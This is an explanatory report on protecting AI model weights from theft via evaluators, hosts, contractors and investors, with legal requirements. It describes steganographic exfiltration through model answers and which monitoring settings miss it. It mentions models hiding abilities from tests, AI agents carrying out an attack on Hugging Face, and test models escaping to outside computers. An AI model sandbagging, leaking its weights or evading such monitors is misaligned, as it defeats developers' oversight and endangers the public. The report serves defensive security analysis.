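Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with too little access will pass dangerous models. They reviewed evaluation reports and research on testing methods, and they base their argument on the limits of black-box tests. An evaluator can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts, and the result depends on the evaluator's skill at writing them. If a model fails a test, the evaluator may be unable to tell whether the model lacks the ability or is refusing to show it.

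Word probabilities help evaluators measure how often a model would give a rare answer. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks 1,000 times has less than a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. But a public service that received the question ten million times would give that answer about 1,000 times. With grey-box access, the evaluator can supply the answer and calculate its probability directly by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to each successive word. This works only for answers that the evaluator thinks of checking.

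Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a model's earlier training has hidden. If a little extra training on harmless examples stops the model from refusing, it still had the ability behind those refusals. White-box access allows stronger tests, including attacks that alter the model's activations as it runs. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which such attacks found dangerous behaviour that queries had missed. They also expect deeper access to correct some false alarms, because evaluators could repeat their tests and understand the results better.

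A short evaluation period limits what evaluators can do, whatever their level of access. Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues say that in three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run existing tests and find obvious problems but cannot design new tests for the model they are evaluating.

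Evaluators who test only the finished model can also miss problems that arise earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says such tests could not have caught the problem behind the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried out the attack much earlier in development. Apollo sells evaluations and would gain from deeper access, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

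A developer that refuses all outside testing removes one set of accounts and visitors that an attacker could use, but it also gives up the chance that an outsider will notice a dangerous ability before the model is released. A thief who stole the model would get that ability too. Charnock and colleagues did not measure how often each kind of access changes an evaluator's conclusion, so a developer can't calculate how much safety each extra permission adds.

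### Keeping secrets from both sides

Evaluators also have test questions to protect. If a developer sees the questions, it can train the model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the score then means little. Some questions about biological weapons would be dangerous to publish. Researchers working on mutual privacy want to run a test that keeps the weights from the evaluator and the questions from the developer.

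One proposal uses the kind of secure enclave that hardware makers sell for confidential computing. The developer loads the encrypted model, the evaluator loads the encrypted questions, and the enclave releases only the results that both have agreed on. Another uses zero-knowledge proofs, which prove mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs. Charnock and colleagues think these tools could allow deeper tests but say the tools must first become more efficient on large computations. One enclave system they cite requires every participant to be online at once.

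The physical attacks on enclaves described earlier would affect this arrangement differently from ordinary cloud hosting. If the enclave is in the developer's own building, the person best placed to attach a device to its memory works for the developer, so the evaluator's questions would be at more risk than the weights.

### Why developers limit access

Developers' reasons for limiting evaluators' access mostly concern know-how and misuse. An evaluator who can see a model's word probabilities may be able to work out its size and parts of its architecture. Researchers have recovered such details from commercial models through their public interfaces. An evaluator may also learn which prompts defeat a safeguard, and that knowledge could be misused. Embarrassing results could become public, and deeper access takes up the time of engineers who are preparing a release.

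Evaluators who work for several developers are a particular worry because they may carry ideas from one to another without copying a file or even noticing. Anthropic gives this reason for normally withholding model architecture from its embedded evaluators, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

The risk of theft is a strong objection to giving evaluators a copy of the weights, but a weaker one to deeper testing in general. Evaluators can run some grey-box and white-box tests through an interface or on the developer's premises, as Charnock and colleagues point out. They conclude that methods from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically and supervised reading rooms, can likely reduce the security risks to an acceptable level. That is plausible for ordinary leaks, but they offer no test of these methods against an intelligence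 service that has recruited an evaluator.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted the files on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network whose users can download files from one another. The largest version had 65 billion weights and took up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, small enough to share over a home internet connection.

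Complete weights were exposed, so this was a loss of the model itself and not just unauthorised use. Hurel and colleagues classify it as accidental exposure and blame human error, technical error and inadequate protection. It was accidental on Meta's part, since Meta did not intend to publish the model, but whoever uploaded the files must have done so on purpose. No attacker had to break into Meta to get them.

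The recipients were approved researchers, a broader group than the few organisations that now test unreleased models under contract. Meta had also chosen to distribute LLaMA for research and later published its successors openly, so it took less care with these weights than a developer of closed models would. The case is weak evidence about METR's or AISI's reliability, but much better evidence that a file is harder to keep secret when many people have copies, because its secrecy depends on the least careful of them.

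Meta could have let the same researchers query LLaMA, read its activations and fine-tune it on Meta's own servers. The researchers would have lost some freedom to experiment, but their accounts alone would not have let anyone post the weights.

### Test environments that reached the outside world

Evaluation failed in a different way in 2026, when setup mistakes in some cybersecurity tests run with Irregular left supposedly closed environments connected to the internet. Models meant to attack practice targets reached computers belonging to outside organisations. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six affected, or about one in 23,500. The total of four from the larger transcript search mentioned earlier is consistent with this figure because that search counted evaluations, not runs.

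No public report indicates that any weights were exposed in these incidents. In this kind of test, the model normally runs on its developer's servers and sends commands to a separate environment that carries them out. The faulty connection let those commands out of the environment but did not open a path back to the machines that held the model.

The incidents harmed the outside organisations, which had not agreed to take part. For weight security, the main lesson is that a developer and a specialist firm can both believe an environment is closed when it isn't. A similar mistake would be more serious if the environment contained a password for the developer's storage.

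RUSI's matrix would not have been much help in predicting this failure. Hurel and colleagues mention model misbehaviour but deliberately concentrate on risks that people cause or make worse. In these tests, people made the mistake and a model acted on it. As models become better at cyberattacks, an evaluator's environment has to contain the model under test as well as keep intruders out.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

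After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit investigate on site. They had six days over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers.

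On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators permanently inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access". By the end of November, both companies had announced arrangements.

| Evaluator | What it can use | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people, announced 15 October) | Company laptops, an office and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams; conversations with employees | No customer data, legally protected communications or, normally, model architecture |
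| Apollo at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Relevant code and data, training results, queries to unfinished models | Agreed questions, models and periods; only employees OpenAI has authorised |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks from early December) | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; raw chains of thought; selected evaluations | OpenAI approves the staff and any extra access |
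| METR at OpenAI | Queries to checkpoints and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of model internals during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator, and METR is so far the only one in the top tier, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. METR can publish without permission, although Anthropic can demand that it remove a few kinds of information.

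OpenAI's terms are tighter. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the company can withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, technical difficulty or intellectual property, but not because the information is unflattering. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment for the work and may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI's board committee on safety will receive the complete findings.

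Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme did not fulfil Altman's promise.

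Most of the disputed restrictions protect know-how more than weights, although an attacker might learn from Slack messages where the weights are and who can reach them. OpenAI therefore has a security reason to limit this access, but a weaker one than for refusing to share a copy of the weights.

Goodfire's work involves a model's internals, so it comes closest to the access that RUSI's matrix rates as a high risk for theft. How much risk it adds depends on where Goodfire's software runs and what it can export. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists "a secure, on-site environment" among its protocols, and Transluce's staff will use devices that OpenAI supplies. Both measures make it harder to carry data away.

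METR's position at Anthropic carries a different risk, because an attacker who took over one of the team's six laptops would have roughly the access of an employee in a risk team. That should not be enough to copy weights if Anthropic requires a second employee's approval, as it says it does. The team is small compared with Anthropic's own staff, but its six members work for another organisation, and METR is now embedded at two competing developers. In response, Anthropic separates the team even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

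By December, the programmes at OpenAI had produced announcements but few results. Transluce's six weeks will end in January 2027 at the earliest, and it plans a fuller assessment soon afterwards. Apollo has promised two reports. Neither company has announced a loss of weights or other secrets through an embedded evaluator, but the arrangements are only weeks old.

### Audits that developers cannot refuse

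European law could bring in outsiders whom a developer did not choose. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and assess their risks. The code of practice that details these duties commits its signatories to give independent evaluators enough access, information, time and resources. Where appropriate, this includes access to models' internal components and to versions without safeguards.

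The code does not define "appropriate" access precisely. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access could suit a minor update, grey-box access a large gain in ability, and white-box access a case where the decision to release a model depends on the result. If regulators adopted that reading, outside evaluators would have the deepest access to the models that a thief would most want.

The AI Act also allows the European Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A developer can negotiate with METR or turn AISI away, but it could be fined for refusing the Commission. The law does not require the Commission to keep its own copy of the weights, and an evaluation through the developer's API would avoid creating one.

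In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, and OpenAI presented its four assessors partly as a way of meeting it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The signatories agreed to independent assessments of their safety controls. An auditor can check many of those controls from documents, logs and interviews, without access to the model.

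## How access could be narrowed and at what cost

A developer can withhold its weights from a partner, make the partner's copy unreadable or hard to carry away, or limit what the partner's staff can do and learn. Withholding the weights protects them best, because the partner's site then has no copy to steal, but it also loses the developer the most business. No AI company has published a full trial of any of these measures, so most of the evidence comes from reasoning, other industries and small research tests.

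### Fewer sites and fewer copies

A developer can keep fewer copies of a model's weights by serving it from fewer data centres and deleting backups, old snapshots and experimental variants it no longer needs. If each site independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is about 14 per cent with thirty sites and about 5 per cent with ten. The benefit is smaller if one host runs all the sites, because a thief who controls that host's log-in system may be able to reach every site.

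The main drawback of closing sites is lost serving capacity. A developer that already has more demand than computing power would have to turn customers away if it closed two thirds of its sites. An outage at one of the remaining sites would also affect a larger share of its customers. The developer would depend on fewer suppliers too, and a host has less reason to accept strict security terms if it knows the developer can't leave.

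A cheaper option is to restrict only the most sensitive models. Unreleased models and versions without safeguards have few users, so a developer could keep them at one or two sites and run its popular models everywhere. It would have to reserve machines for the restricted models, and some of those machines would sit idle. Anthropic's prospectus instead describes a single pool of computing that all its work shares.

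No frontier developer has announced that it is reducing its number of sites. Anthropic added several hosts in 2026, and OpenAI gained the right to sell its products through any cloud provider.

### Keys, approvals and logs outside the host's control

If a host has to hold the weights, the developer can encrypt them, keep the key, and release it only after attestation. Because someone with physical access can forge an attestation, the key system should also check each request against a list of known processors and planned restarts.

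Developer-held keys make a service more fragile. If the key system fails, machines already running can continue, but none can restart or load a new model. The developer therefore needs spare key servers in several places and has to protect each one. No frontier developer has confirmed that it serves all its models this way.

Another control requires two people to approve any access to the weights, so a thief has to recruit or deceive both. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* lists this among the practices the company adopted from other security-conscious organisations. The rule limits the developer's own staff and any contractor or evaluator with an account on the developer's systems. To limit a host as well, the contract would have to extend the rule to physical work, for instance by requiring one of the developer's employees to be present whenever a technician opens a server.

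Requiring approvals slows work. If engineers make 200 requests a week and each takes a colleague five minutes to check, the checks take about 17 hours a week. Reviewers with that many requests may start approving them unread, in which case the approvals would still delay work but no longer provide protection.

Access logs are also more useful if the host does not control them, because a host that keeps the only record of its staff's actions can change it. The developer can ask for each entry to be sent immediately to a system run by the developer or an independent firm. If each entry also contains a hash of the previous one, deleting an entry later leaves a detectable break in the chain. The 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service supports keeping separate logs, because the State Department discovered the attackers in its own records.

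Logs cannot show events that no machine recorded, such as someone reading memory through an attached device. Staff also have to investigate the alerts that logs trigger, and a host may refuse to share records that describe its other customers. Anthropic says it has central logs with automatic alerts, but its public description does not show whether they cover the hosts' own technicians.

Some of these controls depend on the developer knowing how its partners work. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, quoted by METR and since replaced, required the company to document how its models would meet its security criteria even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. Anthropic has not published that documentation for its hosts, so outsiders cannot compare one host with another.

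### Egress limits

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a blog post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, suggests that a developer might be able to cap the data leaving its inference servers so tightly that an attacker who controlled all of them still could not get the weights out. The post treats this as a possibility worth testing and says such limits are relatively simple to enforce.

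The table shows how long it would take to transfer a one-terabyte copy of the weights out under different limits. A thief can shrink the copy to a quarter of its size by storing each weight in four bits instead of sixteen, but this makes the model somewhat worse.

| Limit on outgoing data | Full copy (1 terabyte) | Compressed copy (250 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 10-gigabit link, no cap | 13 minutes | 3 minutes |
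| 1 terabyte a day | 1 day | 6 hours |
| 100 gigabytes a day | 10 days | 2.5 days |
| 10 gigabytes a day | 100 days | 25 days |
| 10 gigabytes a day at each of ten sites, all under the thief's control | 10 days | 2.5 days |

A 100-day delay gives the developer time to notice the transfer and stop it. The stolen model would also be older by the time the thief had all of it. The last row shows that a cap at each site is not enough if an attacker can take a different part of the weights from each one, so the developer also has to monitor the total across all its hosts.

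The main objection to capping outbound data is that a busy service has to send a lot of it. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025), traffic in and out of providers' data centres is often hundreds of gigabytes a day. A cap of 10 gigabytes allows about five million text answers of 2,000 characters each, and far fewer if the model also produces images or files. That cap would suit a research cluster or a small site, but the largest services would need one so high that it gave little protection.

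Even a high cap on outgoing data slows theft somewhat. If customers use 900 gigabytes of a one-terabyte daily allowance, a thief can take only the remaining 100 gigabytes before customers stop receiving answers and complain. Copying a one-terabyte model would then take ten days instead of one. But the developer has to leave spare capacity for busy hours, and a thief can use it whenever demand is low.

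Anthropic described its egress limits as preliminary when it introduced them in 2025. Such limits work mainly against outsiders who have broken into a host's systems, because the host may be able to change a limit set in network equipment it runs.

### Checking answers for hidden data

An attacker who controls an inference server can avoid sending suspicious files by hiding the weights in ordinary answers, a technique called steganography. For example, when two words would fit almost equally well next, the server could choose one to send a 0 or the other to send a 1. An accomplice posing as a customer could then collect the data from answers that look normal.

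Rinberg and colleagues propose replaying a model's answers on a separate, trusted server. A model normally uses random numbers, generated from a starting value called a seed, to choose among likely words. A server with the same model, prompt and seed can work out which word the model should have chosen and flag unlikely differences. It can process a finished answer all at once instead of word by word, which typically gives three to ten times the throughput.

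Rinberg and colleagues tested a check that replays a model's answers to see whether the words match. On the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, it reduced the information an attacker could hide in the answers to less than 0.5 per cent of what was otherwise possible. The researchers estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model with about a terabyte of traffic a day would take over 200 days instead of one. The check would not help if the model had been built to reveal its own weights, because replaying the answer would then produce the same words.

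Servers that are not leaking weights also produce some differences, because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. The 2025 paper gives its false-alarm rate as below 1 per cent in one place and 0.01 per cent in another. At a terabyte of text a day, or roughly 250 billion tokens, even the lower rate would flag about 25 million harmless tokens daily, so someone has to decide how many flags justify an alarm.

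In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested a simple version of the 2025 rule that raises an alarm at the first token rated dangerous. It raised alarms in 98 to 100 per cent of their normal traffic sequences and missed every attack in which the attacker did not know the seed. The later team chose this version themselves, since the 2025 paper did not specify how to combine evidence over time, but the result shows that the original method was not ready for a real service. Keri Warr, who works at Anthropic, co-wrote both papers.

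The newer method adds up evidence over many answers. It starts with a score of one, raises the score after an answer with a difference that rounding seldom causes, and lowers it after an answer without one. It triggers an alarm when the score reaches 200. If traffic still resembles the normal traffic used to set up the test, the chance that the method ever triggers a false alarm is below 1 per cent.

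This method caught every attack by someone who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and gave no false alarms. An attacker who knows the seed can hide data only where two words are nearly tied, so the changes look like rounding errors. The results against that attacker depended on the model and how much data the attacker tried to hide.

| Model | Hidden data per token | Attacks caught within 250 answers |
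|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.018 bits | 46% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 bits | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010 bits | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.026 bits | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 bits | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 bits | 0% |

At 0.03 bits per token, 250 billion tokens a day would carry slightly less than a gigabyte of hidden data, so a terabyte would take nearly three years. A 256-bit encryption key, however, would need only about 8,400 tokens, or a few dozen answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that low rates can slow bulk theft without stopping the theft of small secrets. A host that already stores the encrypted weights needs only the key to read them. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping keys off machines that answer customers, though those machines still need some way to decrypt the model.

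Replaying answers also requires extra machines, and the trusted server needs its own copy of the weights. The test has to be set up again when the model or serving software changes. Neither paper reports that a developer uses the test in a live service.

### Test environments and expiring log-ins for evaluators

Hurel and colleagues set out controls for evaluators in their RUSI study and say who should be responsible for them. They assign the technical controls to the developer, and most of the procedures and all the contract terms to the developer and evaluator jointly. The table lists some of these controls.

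| Problem | Technical controls | Procedures and contract terms |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Secure enclaves; environments that allow no export | Session logs; staff screening; destruction of data after the test |
| Reconstruction of methods | An interface limited to the agreed test | Review of query patterns; a ban on collecting answers for distillation |
| Stolen log-ins | A second log-in step; hardware keys; narrow permissions | A check of the evaluator's own security before access begins |
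| Access that outlasts the test | Credentials that expire automatically | A checklist for ending access; searches for dormant accounts |

In an environment that allows no export, evaluators bring their tools in and run them next to the model, and no results leave until someone has reviewed them. The study does not specifically list testing on the developer's premises, but OpenAI's assessors now work in a secure environment on site.

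Expiring credentials limit how long a stolen log-in remains useful. Hurel and colleagues cite an August 2025 attack on Salesloft as an example of credential theft. Salesloft's customers had connected its Drift chatbot to their Salesforce accounts. The attackers stole the chatbot's access tokens, copied large volumes of customer data and looked for further passwords and keys. Some of the tokens were refresh tokens, which let a program renew its access after it expires. Expiry therefore helps only if the right to renew access ends too.

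The study rates the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest form of access, yet its list of controls has no entry for tampering. It mentions isolated fine-tuning only as a defence against jailbreaks. A developer should also test changes on a temporary copy and delete it afterwards, so that an evaluator's changes cannot reach the public version.

Tighter controls can weaken testing. If each batch of results waits a day for review and an evaluator needs ten batches in sequence, reviews take up half of a 20-day evaluation. Monitoring every session would also show the developer the evaluator's test questions. Small research groups may not be able to afford the required security checks.

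Hurel and colleagues call for systematic data on how well security controls work, which nobody has yet collected. They also cite a 2025 British government paper that found evaluators already struggle to get the information they need.

### Split projects and temporary access for contractors

Contractors rarely need the weights, so the aim is to limit what they learn and which models they can use. A developer can divide a project among several labelling firms so that none sees all of it. If each firm has an independent 10 per cent chance of a breach each year, using three firms instead of one raises the yearly chance that something leaks from 10 to 27 per cent, but lowers the chance that everything leaks from 10 to 0.1 per cent.

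Splitting a project among several firms leaks the same share of the material, on average, as giving it all to one, so it helps only if the parts are worth much less separately than together. It works for a long set of instructions covering many skills, but poorly for one valuable grading rule that every worker needs. It also makes it harder to keep ratings consistent, because each firm may interpret the instructions differently.

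Disguising project names is much less burdensome. A developer can use random names, change them regularly and store the list that decodes them on its own systems. Random names would have made the Mythos group's reported guess much harder, but names eventually leak, so the server still needs to check each account's permissions.

A contractor also doesn't need permanent access to an unreleased model. The developer can open an account for one task or shift and close it afterwards, so a stolen password stops working when the work ends. For many tasks, it can remove live access by having workers rate saved answers. Saved answers are less useful when a specialist needs to question the model and follow up on its replies. Opening and closing accounts also takes time when a labelling firm has thousands of freelancers who come and go.

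No developer has published how it divides projects, how it manages contractors' accounts, or whether the Mercor breach changed its methods. Contractors who maintain servers need stricter controls than labellers do, including the two-person rule and developer-issued computers.

### Information barriers for investors

An information barrier separates people who receive confidential information from colleagues who could misuse it. Banks have long used such barriers between staff who advise companies and staff who trade shares. At a technology company that invests in a developer, the investment team would use separate accounts and could not share briefings with the team building a competing model.

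The developer can write such a barrier into the contract but cannot easily check whether people obey it. Limiting the investor's rights to technical information is a stronger protection, because an investor cannot leak what it never received. The contract could give the investor financial accounts, forecasts and test results but no training methods or architecture, and require its board observer to leave when directors discuss unreleased models.

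Investors who know less may offer a lower price or ask for other guarantees. As a compromise, an independent expert could read technical documents at the developer's office and tell the investor only the conclusions. The closest public example of narrower rights is OpenAI's decision in 2026 to wind down its transfers of frontier research to Microsoft.

### Comparing the costs

The costs fall on different people, which affects how willingly a developer will accept them.

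| Measure | Main cost | Who bears most of it | Public evidence of use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer sites | Lost serving capacity; dependence on fewer suppliers | Developer and customers | None |
| Developer-held keys | Engineering work; risk of outages | Developer | No confirmed use for a whole frontier service |
| Two-person approval | Slower work | Developer's staff | Anthropic |
| Egress limits | Less room for busy services | Developer | Anthropic |
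| Replay of answers | Extra machines; another copy of the weights | Developer | Research only |
| Controlled test environments | Weaker or slower testing | Evaluators and the public | OpenAI |
| Split projects and temporary access | Less consistent work; more administration | Contractors and developer | Little |
| Narrower investor rights | Less favourable terms for raising money | Developer | OpenAI, with Microsoft |

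A developer under pressure will tend to choose measures that burden others instead. It loses almost no revenue by restricting evaluators, but it loses customers immediately if it closes a data centre. Closing the data centre protects the weights more, though, because a host usually has working copies of them and an evaluator usually has none.

Measures can also work against each other. Using fewer hosts reduces the number of copies but makes it harder to leave a careless one. Replaying answers slows theft from serving machines but creates another place to steal from. Two-person approval and temporary accounts have few such side effects, so a developer can adopt them before making more expensive decisions about where its models should run.

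### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union all address weight security, but none sets a fixed technical standard for partners. California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. According to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the framework must describe how the company secures "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Partners are external parties, so a developer has to consider that they might steal the weights.

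The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses almost the same words. Its framework duty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the current version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (2026).

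The New York act does not define "unreleased model weights." The phrase could mean all weights that the developer has not published, including those of Claude or GPT on a host's serving machines, or only the weights of models that the public cannot yet use. Under the second meaning, the duty would not cover most of the copies at cloud hosts. The first meaning fits the law's purpose better, since weights can still be stolen after the public gains access to a model.

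New York's definition of "deploy" excludes giving a third party a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, so a copy on an evaluator's server would probably count as unreleased under either meaning. But the act places the duty to protect the weights on the developer. A labelling firm or cloud host has no separate duty unless it is also a large developer.

Both states let developers set their own level of protection. A developer can therefore comply by following a weak framework, but can be penalized for failing to follow a stronger one. New York's act caps the penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Anthropic earned $1 million about every eleven minutes in the second quarter of 2026. The act also lets a developer argue that someone else, possibly a careless partner, was responsible for the harm.

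A developer does not always have to report a theft of weights. New York counts unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration, as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The developer then normally has 72 hours to report it. A foreign government could copy a model and use it quietly without triggering that rule. An analysis by the California State Assembly says that late changes to SB 53 similarly limited some categories of incident to those that cause harm. The changes also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They removed the law's whistleblower protections for contractors, who are among the people most likely to see weak security at a partner.

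New York also requires developers to disclose their owners. A private company must list everyone who holds at least 5 per cent, but a publicly traded one must list only holders of at least 50 per cent. OpenAI would probably have to name Microsoft under this rule, but Anthropic, now publicly traded, would not have to name Amazon. The disclosure does not cover what information the shareholders receive.

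New York's financial regulator could make the state's rules more specific. It has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and has broad powers to write rules under the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The regulator could use these powers to ask how developers check their hosts and suppliers. The same summary warns that both state laws may conflict with federal efforts to limit state regulation of AI.

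The European code is stricter about evidence. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they meet their duties under the AI Act. ASIS International, a professional association for security managers, says the code requires adequate protection against theft, including by insiders, for models and physical infrastructure throughout a model's life. The security duty continues until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so it also covers an old snapshot on a host's storage. The duty does not apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download.

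Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a developer must tell the EU's AI Office which attackers it aims to stop, what protections it has and how they meet that aim. The code lists RAND's report on weights as relevant guidance. A developer that replaces one of the code's listed protections must explain why its alternative is equally effective, and it must supply any available reports from independent security reviews. The AI Office can therefore ask how a developer protects weights on machines it does not own. The public may not see the answer, because developers must send the full report to the AI Office but may do so through a private channel.
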